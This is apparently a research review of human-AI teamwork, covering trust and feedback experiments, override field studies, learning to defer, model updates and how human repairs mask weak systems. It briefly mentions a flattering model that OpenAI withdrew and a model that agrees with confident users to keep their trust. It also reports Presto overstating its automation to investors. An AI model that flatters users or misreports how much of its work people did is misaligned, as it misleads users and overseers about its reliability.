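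Jones and colleagues tested whether people notice that a chatbot is consistently right or wrong. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. On the first four, it argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. The experiment that randomised feedback had 420 students. On the fifth question, the chatbot always argued against each student's most confident correct answer. Some students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

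Among students who had conversations and feedback, 67% gave in to the chatbot if its four previous answers had been right and 21% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, students never learned the right answers, and the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Another experiment without feedback, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found no overall learning about an AI's recommendations.

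This is good evidence that feedback makes students' trust follow the chatbot's track record, but not that it improves their decisions. On the last question, every student's first answer was correct and the chatbot's was wrong, so students who switched to its answer made an error. Feedback lowered the share who kept the right answer from 62% to 33% when the chatbot had previously been reliable, and raised it from 52% to 79% when it had been unreliable. Averaged over the two groups, accuracy was about 56% with feedback and 57% without. In ordinary use, past accuracy is usually a better guide than in this test, so the same change in trust should do more good.

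In an earlier experiment by the same team, everyone received feedback and the chatbot was right on the last question for half of the participants. Their accuracy on that question went from 51% before the conversation to 47% afterwards. They had learned something about the chatbot in general from four results, but not enough to judge its next argument.

People may also fail to use the feedback they get. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 cases, they learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate did not change.

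This sounds like stubbornness, but often a single result should hardly change an estimate. The researchers compared people with a formula that treats a starting belief p as if it came from S earlier cases. After c successes and f failures, the new estimate is

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

With p = 70% and S = 10, one success raises the estimate to 72.7% and one failure lowers it to 63.6%. Someone who answers in round numbers would report no change after the success. When people did change their estimates, the average size of the change was close to the formula's. Everyone in this experiment got feedback, so it can't measure the effect of feedback.

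Telling people how far to trust an AI might help, but it can have the same drawback as the changes in presentation described earlier. In one condition of *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), this guidance made people accept less wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice (80% compared with 73%), and their decisions became no more accurate. When people can't tell right advice from wrong, being more cautious about all of it prevents about as many good decisions as bad ones.

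### Could anyone have found the right answer?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline object to the common conclusion from laboratory studies that people use AI badly. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), they argue that researchers can blame people for poor decisions only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from the same information. That person would need to know how likely each outcome is to begin with, how the AI's advice relates to the truth, and how the researchers will score the answers. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed. Only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information in at least one condition.

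Someone who sees an AI label a hotel review as fake, but doesn't know how accurate the AI is or how many of the reviews are fake, cannot work out by reasoning alone whether to defer to it. Outcome feedback supplies part of this missing information, as does a set of solved examples at the start.

If a team scored 69% and the AI alone 73%, the team did worse, even if its members were not to blame because they could not have known better. The objection does cast doubt on whether the result applies to other settings. A pathologist who sees confirmed diagnoses every week may do far better than a participant who judges 30 cases without learning the outcomes. But many workplaces give people no more information than the laboratory does, and the poor results may be realistic there.

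Hullman and colleagues also warn against judging a decision by how it turned out. If the forecast gives a high chance of rain, taking an umbrella is sensible even if the day stays dry. Outcome feedback encourages this mistake because it shows people what happened, not whether the decision was sensible. The speed-dating participants who turned against a good AI after one failure may have made this mistake.

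The effect of feedback on measured accuracy also depends on which kind of error participants are trying to minimize. Ahn's team paid people according to squared error but mainly reported absolute error. Suppose a couple has a 70% chance of a second date. Answering 70% gives the lowest possible expected squared error, 0.21, and an expected absolute error of 0.42. Answering 100% raises the expected squared error to 0.30 but lowers the expected absolute error to 0.30. Someone who gives more extreme predictions than the AI can therefore appear more accurate by absolute error while earning less money. The team also checked its results with squared error.

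### Overrides in shops, courts and warehouses

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because experienced people make familiar decisions and the employer can measure the consequences. They test whether people's changes to a recommendation improve the outcome, but not whether feedback improves those changes.

Two experiments in the car-parts trade gave opposite answers. In one, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, a retailer let its merchants override the decisions of a data-driven tool. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, though they raised it for products in their growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool has years of sales data for an old product but little for a new one, and a merchant may know something useful about the new product, such as which cars will soon need the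 part.

In the other experiment, merchants could change only the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that this raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The experiment covered 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers. Changing the forecast may have worked better than changing the final decision because it let people add what they knew while the algorithm still did the calculation. But no experiment has compared the two approaches directly, and the retailers, products or tools may also have differed between the experiments.

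Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily bring more profit. For example, a small error on a high-margin part may cost more than a large error on a cheap one. Merchants who got feedback only on the accuracy of their forecasts could therefore learn the wrong lesson.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises field data from another large retailer that fit the pattern for new products. Managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when it had little past data or conditions were very uncertain. They made results worse when colleagues put pressure on them or their incentives favoured inaccurate forecasts. More feedback on accuracy would not help much in those cases, because the managers may already know that the forecast is wrong.

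Managers can also hold information that an algorithm lacks. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases from either managers or an algorithm. Using the algorithm cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The algorithm replaced the managers entirely, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if managers had corrected its lists.

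The results for bail decisions are much less encouraging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. This was not a randomised experiment, and the researchers had to estimate outcomes that nobody observed. Judges also don't see these outcomes. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have come back to court, so the judge gets no feedback about detaining someone by mistake.

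In medicine, human and AI diagnoses can be combined without anyone having to learn when to override the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that used a fixed rule to pool over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models, covering more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than either people or AI alone because the two make different kinds of errors. The study did not measure whether anyone's health improved, since the cases were realistic descriptions and not patients under treatment.

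An employer can also learn from overrides and change the algorithm. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. According to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, workers depart from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slows packing on average. Some departures are improvements, because the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't. Others happen because the instructions are too complicated to be worth following.

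Researchers trained an algorithm to predict when workers would depart from packing instructions, and randomly assigned orders to the new or the old version. For the packages it targeted, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut average packing time by 4.5%. The workers did not have to learn anything new, because the company adapted its instructions to what they were likely to do.

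## Training and updating an AI for the team's result

Alibaba cut packing times by adjusting its algorithm to how workers were likely to respond to its instructions. Most developers instead train an AI to be as accurate as possible on its own and expect the team to benefit. This fails when the more accurate AI makes mistakes that people can't catch.

Suppose the drone software comes in two versions, and the analyst has to identify 100 objects, 80 filmed in daylight and 20 at dusk. The first version identifies 90 objects correctly and is equally accurate in both conditions. The analyst can't tell which answers are wrong and accepts them all, so the pair scores 90. The second version identifies only 85 correctly, but all 15 errors occur at dusk. The analyst accepts its daylight answers, judges the dusk objects without it, and gets 16 of those 20 right, so the pair scores 96.

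Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built this idea into training. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving a case costs λ points of effort. A rational person accepts when the AI's confidence is at least

a − λ / (1 + β)

where a is the person's own accuracy. For a person who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below it the person ignores the AI, so its accuracy there makes no difference to the team. Training can give up accuracy on those cases to gain it on cases where the person will accept the answer.

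Bansal and colleagues used equations to simulate the people in their experiments. On an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the point, the AI's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the team's average score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets about lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the team's score fell. For reoffending and one of the lending datasets, it fell to 0.5, the score a person gets by solving every case alone, apparently because the retrained models had become too unsure for anyone to accept their answers. The models had been trained on a version of the score that also counts the model's stated confidence, and that version mostly rose. Training an AI for the team's result is sound in principle, but this way of doing it was unreliable.

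People may also stop listening to an AI that is strong where they are weak. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who trusts their own judgment when confident and, when unsure, follows the AI with a probability equal to the share of confident cases on which the two agree. For example, the AI might be right on 90% of the cases where the person is unsure, and the person on 60%. If the two agree on 70% of the confident cases, the pair gets 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81% of the unsure cases right. If they agree on 95%, the pair gets 88.5% right.

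Amin and colleagues train one model to agree with the person and another to cover the person's weak areas, and switch between them, because a single model cannot fully do both. Team accuracy rose by up to 9% compared with a standard AI, although each of the two models was less accurate alone. The tests used real data on people's accuracy and confidence, but the researchers assumed the rule for trust instead of observing it. An AI that agrees with confident people to keep their trust also leaves their confident mistakes uncorrected. This is uncomfortably close to the behavior of the flattering model that OpenAI had to withdraw.

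### Learning to defer

In all these examples the person makes the final decision. In learning to defer, the system decides who answers. It either gives its own answer or passes the case to a person, and training covers both choices at once. The number that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

average of (1 − d) · e_AI + d · (e_person + c)

where d is 1 if the system passes the case on and 0 if it keeps it. Each e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and c is the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. An experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sets c at 0.05, so 20 consultations cost as much as one mistake.

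For the best results, the system should pass a case to the person when the person's chance of being right, minus a time penalty c, is higher than the AI's. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the same rule without the time penalty. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right and the person 84%, a penalty of 0.05 makes the system keep the case. The AI's errors count only on the cases it keeps, so a small model can be trained to do well on those even if it does worse on the rest.

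In practice, d jumps between 0 and 1, and training by small adjustments needs something smoother. The usual solution treats "pass it on" as one more possible answer. For each training case, the program reduces

−log P(right answer) − k · log P(pass it on)

where k is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 otherwise. Each case therefore makes the right answer more likely, and cases that the person solved also make deferral more likely.

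Training an AI for the team's result requires the input, the right answer and the person's answer for every training case. Ordinary training already needs the first two. Collecting the person's answers takes a lot of work, because they are needed case by case: an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which cases the person is good at. A hospital, for example, would need its radiologists to read many scans of the kind that the AI will later handle alone.

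The answers can also go out of date within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's own system takes account of how far into a session a person is and whether their recent answers were right. Mou and colleagues tested it by replaying 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled photographs. Compared with ordinary learning to defer, it raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain could be chance. In simulations of the same three people, most of the gain came from using the usual pattern of accuracy over a session, and withholding feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

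Real people's answers change in response to what the system passes on, which replayed answers can't do. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) gave 226 people 150 pictures of galaxies each, all from a set that a deferring system had passed on, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, another saw 90% smooth, and a third saw 10% smooth. On smooth galaxies, people were right 72% of the time in the balanced group, 62% in the group that saw mostly smooth ones, and 79% in the group that saw few. People who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies likewise did worse on non-smooth ones.

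Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a mixture of answers, and start to doubt correct ones after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided groups, people who finally switched their answer were wrong more often after a longer run. This fits the explanation, but the researchers looked for the pattern only afterwards. Participants received no feedback and no warning about the mixture, and a simple warning might have helped.

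Systems that defer to people can easily produce such mixtures. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three standard methods passed on a tenth of all cases, they passed on 38–48% of the collapsed lungs. Pesenti and colleagues' result means that the person's accuracy in the formula depends partly on which cases the system passes on. If the AI has a 67% chance of being right about a smooth galaxy, passing it to someone with 72% accuracy helps, but it does harm if seeing many similar cases has reduced that person's accuracy to 62%.

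### When a better model makes the team worse

Even a well-matched AI and user can lose their fit when developers release a new version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors.

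In an invented example, version 1 of an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. The user has learned to recognise the other 20 and solves 18 of them, so the team gets 98 right. Version 2 is right on 72 of those 80 cases and 18 of the other 20, or 90 in total. Its compatibility with version 1 is therefore 72/80 = 90%. A user who keeps the old habit accepts the AI's answers on the 80 familiar cases and solves 18 of the other 20 without it. The team now gets 72 + 18 = 90 cases right, 8 fewer than before, even though the AI alone gets 10 more right.

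The user can recover by learning where version 2 fails. If they can solve 9 of the 10 cases it gets wrong, the team gets 99 of 100 cases right, one more than before the update. But if the old habit lasts for 200 cases, the team makes 16 more errors in that time than it would have with version 1. At a gain of one case per hundred, the team needs another 1,600 cases to make up for them.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on real people with a web game in which players looked for defective objects. Players could accept the answer of an AI called Marvin, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or get the correct answer computed for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

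Halfway through the game's 150 rounds, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI, to 85%. When the update brought no new kinds of error, players earned more than they would have without it. When it introduced new kinds of error, they earned less, even though the AI was more accurate, and their results settled again only after they had learned the new pattern. The game deliberately gave players no skill of their own at the task, so such an update should be less harmful for a doctor who can spot a bad recommendation from the patient's symptoms.

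Ordinary training does little to stop an updated model from making new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and measured compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also got right. Scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest was for predicting deaths in hospital, where the new model was more accurate but got wrong 60% of the cases the old model had got right. These scores are probably lower than usual, because updates in real use rarely start from a model trained on only 200 examples.

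### Making updates easier to live with

Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors:

new loss = L + λ · s · L

L is the ordinary loss on a case, s is 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 otherwise, and λ now sets how much new errors matter. With λ = 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts double. In tests on the hospital, credit and reoffending data, a moderate penalty improved compatibility and barely reduced accuracy, but aiming for very high compatibility made the models noticeably less accurate. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well, because the old model's confidence was unreliable.

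In the invented example, a compatible version that kept all 80 old successes and fixed 8 of the old errors would be right on 88 cases, two fewer than version 2, but the team would still score 98 on the first day. Compatibility matters only on cases where a particular user relies on the AI. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adjusted the penalty for each user and improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. However, developers then have to test and maintain many versions of the model.

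Notifying users of an update takes less work. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that simply telling them about an update can help repair trust after failures. But a notice that version 2 is right 90% of the time could encourage the user to accept everything, which would also give a score of 90. If the notice describes the 8 new errors well enough for the user to recognise them and correct 7, the team scores 97.

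Such a description is often impossible to write, because a retrained model's changes may not follow any pattern people can put into words. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how a system's reasoning has changed, and argues that it prolongs the drop in performance after an update. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends the idea to redesigned interfaces and changed oversight procedures, which can also leave a user's mental model out of date.

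Retraining users has the same difficulty, since somebody first has to work out what they should learn. It also takes experts away from their work, and few would accept that every month. Without retraining, users have to learn from the new version's failures. In the earlier experiment on belief changes, Biswas and colleagues found that how far a result departed from people's expectations predicted whether they revised their estimate at all. A failure on a type of case that the AI used to get right is a large surprise, so users may drop the old habit fairly quickly, provided that they find out about the failure.

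Less frequent releases give users time to make up for performance lost during relearning. In the example, the team would do worse than if it had kept version 1 whenever updates of this kind came fewer than 1,800 cases apart. Releasing less often also requires fewer rounds of retesting, but it delays fixes for dangerous faults.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

People's abilities can change as well as the model's. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) followed a changing group of raters through several rounds of the same task. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot was factually accurate. Specially trained raters had already established the right answers.

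The AI fact-checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. They used the share of attempts that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

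Jain and colleagues then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and let people decide the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote 71.3%. Combined accuracy was 89.3%, for a synergy of 1.6 points. This is a simple form of learning to defer that uses a confidence threshold instead of a model of the person. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so they may have slightly overestimated the gain.

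The gain also took a lot of human work. People gave some 1,500 ratings for about 30 more correct verdicts. At their average pace, that is about two hours of work for each additional correct verdict.

The second round tested which kind of help people need on these hard sentences. Nine groups saw different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth worked without help. Only the group that saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly beat the unassisted group, with 73.3% of answers correct compared with 67.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this group scored 79.3% and the unassisted group 71.3%. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% and 61.5%, so the quotations did not lower accuracy.

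People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than the unassisted group when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing arguments didn't help. With nine kinds of help tested, there was roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would look this good by luck, so the result for the quotations needed to be replicated.

The repeat seemed to confirm the advantage, but it compared raters who had quotations with the unassisted raters from the first round. Many of the later raters may have done the task before. In a final round, the researchers ran assisted and unassisted groups at the same time, and the advantage disappeared.

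| Who rated the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI and unassisted people, first round | 89.3% |
| AI and people with quotations, repeat | 91.3% |
| AI and unassisted people, final round | 90.3% |
| AI and people with quotations, final round | 90.5% |

By then, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard ones, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with the AI's verdict and confidence reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues attribute the raters' unaided improvement to practice, on this task and on similar ones for other teams. Some of it may also reflect weaker raters dropping out, since the study compared groups and did not follow the same individuals throughout.

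Dividing the work by confidence was the more durable success because it beat the AI alone in every round. The best kind of help depended on who received it. The AI fact-checker is now several generations old, and people would probably outperform a current model on fewer sentences.

### When the model and the people both keep changing

Developers who keep optimising a human-AI team need up-to-date measurements of both the people and the AI. If they had divided the work when raters were right 75% of the time, the system might pass too few sentences to raters who are now right 83% of the time. It can also pass too many cases to people after a new model becomes more accurate than they are on those cases.

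Normal use doesn't supply these measurements. The system receives the person's answers only on cases it passes on, and Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely passes cases on can't detect that a tired expert has recovered. One remedy is to give a small random share of cases to both the person and the AI, without showing either the other's answer. With 50 such cases a week, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points after one week and between 5 and 6 after four. A team that changes its model every few days can't measure the effect of each change this way unless it handles far more cases.

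Developers also need to keep some users on the old version for a while as a comparison group. Otherwise, they could easily credit an update with an improvement that came from practice, as nearly happened in the fact-checking study. Changing the model, the display and the rule for handing off cases at different times helps for the same reason.

Few researchers have studied both kinds of change together. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, finds only seven works in which people and AI adapt to each other, and almost no measurements of whether this mutual adaptation improves synergy over time.

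An AI can also adapt too closely to one partner. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied a cooking game in which two players have to agree on one of three recipes without talking. AI players succeeded every time with the partner they had learned with, but only 18.75% of the time with unfamiliar partners, because they had developed habits that nobody else could interpret.

The NestRL method trains in stages to avoid this. It first trains simulated partners to adjust to players with fixed habits. It then stops training those partners and trains the final AI with them, so the AI learns how its moves affect a partner that adapts to it. The resulting AI often committed to a recipe early, which gave its partner something to follow.

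With 25 human players, the AI delivered the dish in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for the strongest competing method, and its success rate rose over each round of five games. This is good evidence that training with adaptive partners helps an AI work with new people. But each person played only ten games with it. Its parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it adjusted its play to each person without retraining on their games.

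## How human intervention can hide a weak system

How far people's repairs can mask a weak system depends on three numbers. Let p be the AI's unassisted success rate, r the recovery rate, and h the chance that a person spoils a run that would have succeeded. Joint success is then

T = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

Here p(1 − h) is the share of runs that would have succeeded and that users did not spoil, and (1 − p)r is the share that would have failed but that users saved. The table compares two invented systems whose users never spoil a good run, so h = 0.

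| Per 1,000 tasks | p = 0.60, r = 0.95 | p = 0.90, r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be failures | 400 | 100 |
| Repairs | 380 | 80 |
| Joint success | 98% | 98% |
| Joint success if r falls to 0.50 | 80% | 95% |

The joint scores are identical until people get worse at repairing failures. The gap between joint performance and the system's performance alone can be large in practice. Ankile and colleagues' robot and operator together completed 98% of their episodes, but after one round of corrections the robot placed the nut by itself only 34% of the time.

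Calculating p from the joint score requires a very accurate value of r. With h = 0, the formula becomes p = (T − r) / (1 − r). A joint score of 98% means p is 60% if people repair 95% of failures, but 50% if they repair 96%.

When people repair most of a system's failures, improvements in the system also become harder to detect. If they fix 95% of failures, raising the system's unassisted success rate, p, from 60% to 70% raises the joint success rate only from 98% to 98.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, testers would need about 11,000 supervised runs of each version, compared with about 350 unassisted runs of each.

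The joint score can rank the weaker system above the stronger one. If people spoil 3% of good runs, the system with p = 0.60 scores 96.2% and the one with p = 0.90 scores 95.3%, because the better system has more good runs to spoil.

Counting repairs would reveal the weaker system, since its users make 380 repairs per 1,000 tasks, compared with 80 for users of the stronger one. The weakness stays hidden if nobody records the repairs, the published results omit them, or the people in the test are more skilled or more numerous than those who will do the job later.

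### Call workers and a faulty risk score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score at its child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The software used public records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. But a fault in the database queries replaced some records with zeros, so workers were sometimes shown the wrong score.

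In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the workers' decisions. The decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

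Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls the software marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

A manager who saw only the hotline's overall figures would have thought the software was working properly. Workers sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after the launch, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%.

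The county found the fault some time after the launch and was open about it, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as uncommon. There is no evidence that the call workers knew about the fault. A worker can disregard a low score because the caller describes something alarming, without suspecting that the software is broken. The workers could also look up the original records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed.

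The study doesn't provide a recovery rate. The correct score is only the estimate the software was meant to produce, not the actual danger to a child, and many of the errors were small. The researchers also had to study past decisions, so they could not test which of the workers' advantages mattered.

### Presto's drive-through orders

Nobody at the hotline had kept track of the repairs, but executives at Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for drive-through orders, knew about them and the company left them out of its results. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees what companies tell investors. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto's software turned customers' speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the orders. These workers entered every order in the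 version Presto launched in September 2022, and about 70% in a more advanced version it began testing at a few restaurants in June 2023.

In January 2023, Presto told investors that its system had consistently achieved a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. This rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. The original version of Presto's own technology could not process any order without a remote worker. Even by Presto's definition, the figure was too high for this technology, because the company later disclosed an average of 85% across the restaurants that used it.

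Several senior executives at Presto knew that the system relied on people. In January 2022, one wrote that accuracy was not a major concern with humans in the loop. That October, another warned colleagues not to talk to customers about an "automation rate", because the term implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, an executive objected that Presto was giving investors a figure above 95% when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered the company's shares did not learn how much people were involved until a filing in November 2023, after Presto had found out about the SEC's investigation.

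Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC examined what investors had been told, and made no finding on how many orders were correct or how accurately the software recognised speech. It is also unknown how many orders the software would have got wrong in the later version if people had not entered them. Before September 2022, Presto's units ran on another company's technology. Presto passed on that supplier's completion rates of 95–99% without checking them, and it is unclear how much human help was involved in achieving them.

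### Remote help for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars record human help in detail but don't publish how often it happens. When a car's software can't choose an action with confidence, it sends a request to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path. The software keeps driving and can reject the advice. Tesla also lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

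In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote staff help their vehicles and how often that help changes what the vehicle does. All seven refused to give the frequency, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that it varies. Waymo replied that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time and a fleet of over 3,000 cars, which is more than 40 cars per agent if the whole fleet was out. Waymo logs every interaction and tracks requests by city and time of day, but it considers their frequency a trade secret.

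Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. A car may send a request when it could safely continue, and it usually resolves the question before an agent answers. These are good reasons not to count every request as a failure. But the argument doesn't apply to the share of requests in which an agent's answer changes the car's plan, which Waymo also withheld.

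Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. Remote human agents were available throughout, so this is a joint result. The agents probably contributed little to it directly, because their answers take seconds and are not meant to prevent collisions. Their help could make a much bigger difference to how often a car blocks a junction or breaks a traffic rule, which the crash statistics don't measure.

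Remote help can also cause an error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin that January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote agent in Michigan to confirm whether the bus's signals were on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

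If the car would otherwise have stayed where it was, the agent turned a success into a failure, which would count towards h. But nobody has established what the car would have done without the agent. Other Waymo cars in Austin had also passed stopped school buses, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles the month before to update their software.

For years, regulators collected little information about such help. When the California Public Utilities Commission was preparing new reporting rules, neither of its driverless-taxi programmes required detailed reports of cars that had stopped when they should have been moving. A 2024 decision defined a reportable stop as one that lasts at least two minutes and that the car can't end without outside help. Waymo now reports on its stops every quarter, but claims confidentiality for the data.

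### Better staff in the test than on the job

Even a joint score that includes every repair can mislead a buyer if the test had more operators per robot than the job will. Suppose one operator watches each robot during a trial and repairs 95% of its failures. The buyer then has each operator watch ten robots, and the operators repair only half of the failures. If the robots still succeed on their own 60% of the time (p = 0.60), joint success falls from 98% to 80%.

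ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland research laboratory, recommends matching test conditions to conditions of use. The Pentagon's advice to avoid "golden" crews has the same purpose. Documented cases of misleading staffing are hard to find, perhaps because discovering one would require comparable figures for the people in the test and those who took over from them.

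### What interventions do to training data

Repairs also affect the data developers use to build the next version. When a person prevents a failure, nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

Scotland's health service uses a model called SPARRA to predict which patients will need emergency admission to hospital. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might act on them, which created a practical problem for the developers of the fourth version. Researchers use the term performative prediction for a prediction that changes the outcome it is about.

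In an invented example, 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of emergency admission. The model correctly flags them, their doctors treat them all, and the treatment halves the risk. 200 patients are admitted instead of 400, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. A new model trained on these records predicts a 20% risk for such patients. If doctors act only on scores above 30%, they stop treating these patients and admissions return to 400. The next model, trained on those results, would predict 40% again.

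The paper on SPARRA describes the effect as potential. The distortion would be smaller than in this example if doctors treated only some of the patients or if the treatment were less effective. It would also be easier to correct if the records showed which patients doctors treated because of their scores.

Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it was. The child-welfare score was trained on records from 2010 to 2014, before call workers had scores to respond to. After the launch, workers investigated 71% of the highest-risk calls, up from 58%. One outcome the score predicts is a child's removal from home, which follows an investigation.

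Suppose 20% of these investigations end in a removal. The removal rate among the highest-risk calls then rises from 11.6% to 14.2%, even if the families are no different from before. A new model trained on these records would rate similar families as more dangerous.

The rise in investigations is field evidence that a tool can change the process that produces its future training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not train a new version of the tool, so it is unknown how much this change would affect one. The records also don't show what an investigator would have found for the roughly 55% of calls that workers did not investigate.

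Similar errors can occur with robots that learn from interventions. In Ankile and colleagues' method, the critic's value estimates carry over from frames under robot control to frames under human control. Suppose the robot grips a pen badly, and from there it would finish the task 20% of the time and the operator would finish it 95% of the time. If the operator always takes over at that point, the critic will estimate about a 95% chance of success after a bad grip. The critic's data also includes unassisted test runs, which supply some of the missing failures.

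### When the team's result is the right target

Joint performance may still be the right measure for a system that people will always work with, because its score without them measures performance in a situation that will never occur. Participants in the ARLIS workshop considered the human operator an essential part of the system, and the workshop's report warns that tests of the machine alone will be inadequate.

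Singh and Szajnfarber provide some support from a simulation in which a vehicle has to cross a minefield. The simulated human and AI could divide the work in different ways, such as having the AI suggest a route for the human to approve. Changing the division significantly changed the results, although the technical performance stayed the same. Some teams' results fell outside the range between the human alone and the AI alone, so separate tests could not have predicted them. However, the simulated human followed simple programmed rules, and real people might respond differently.

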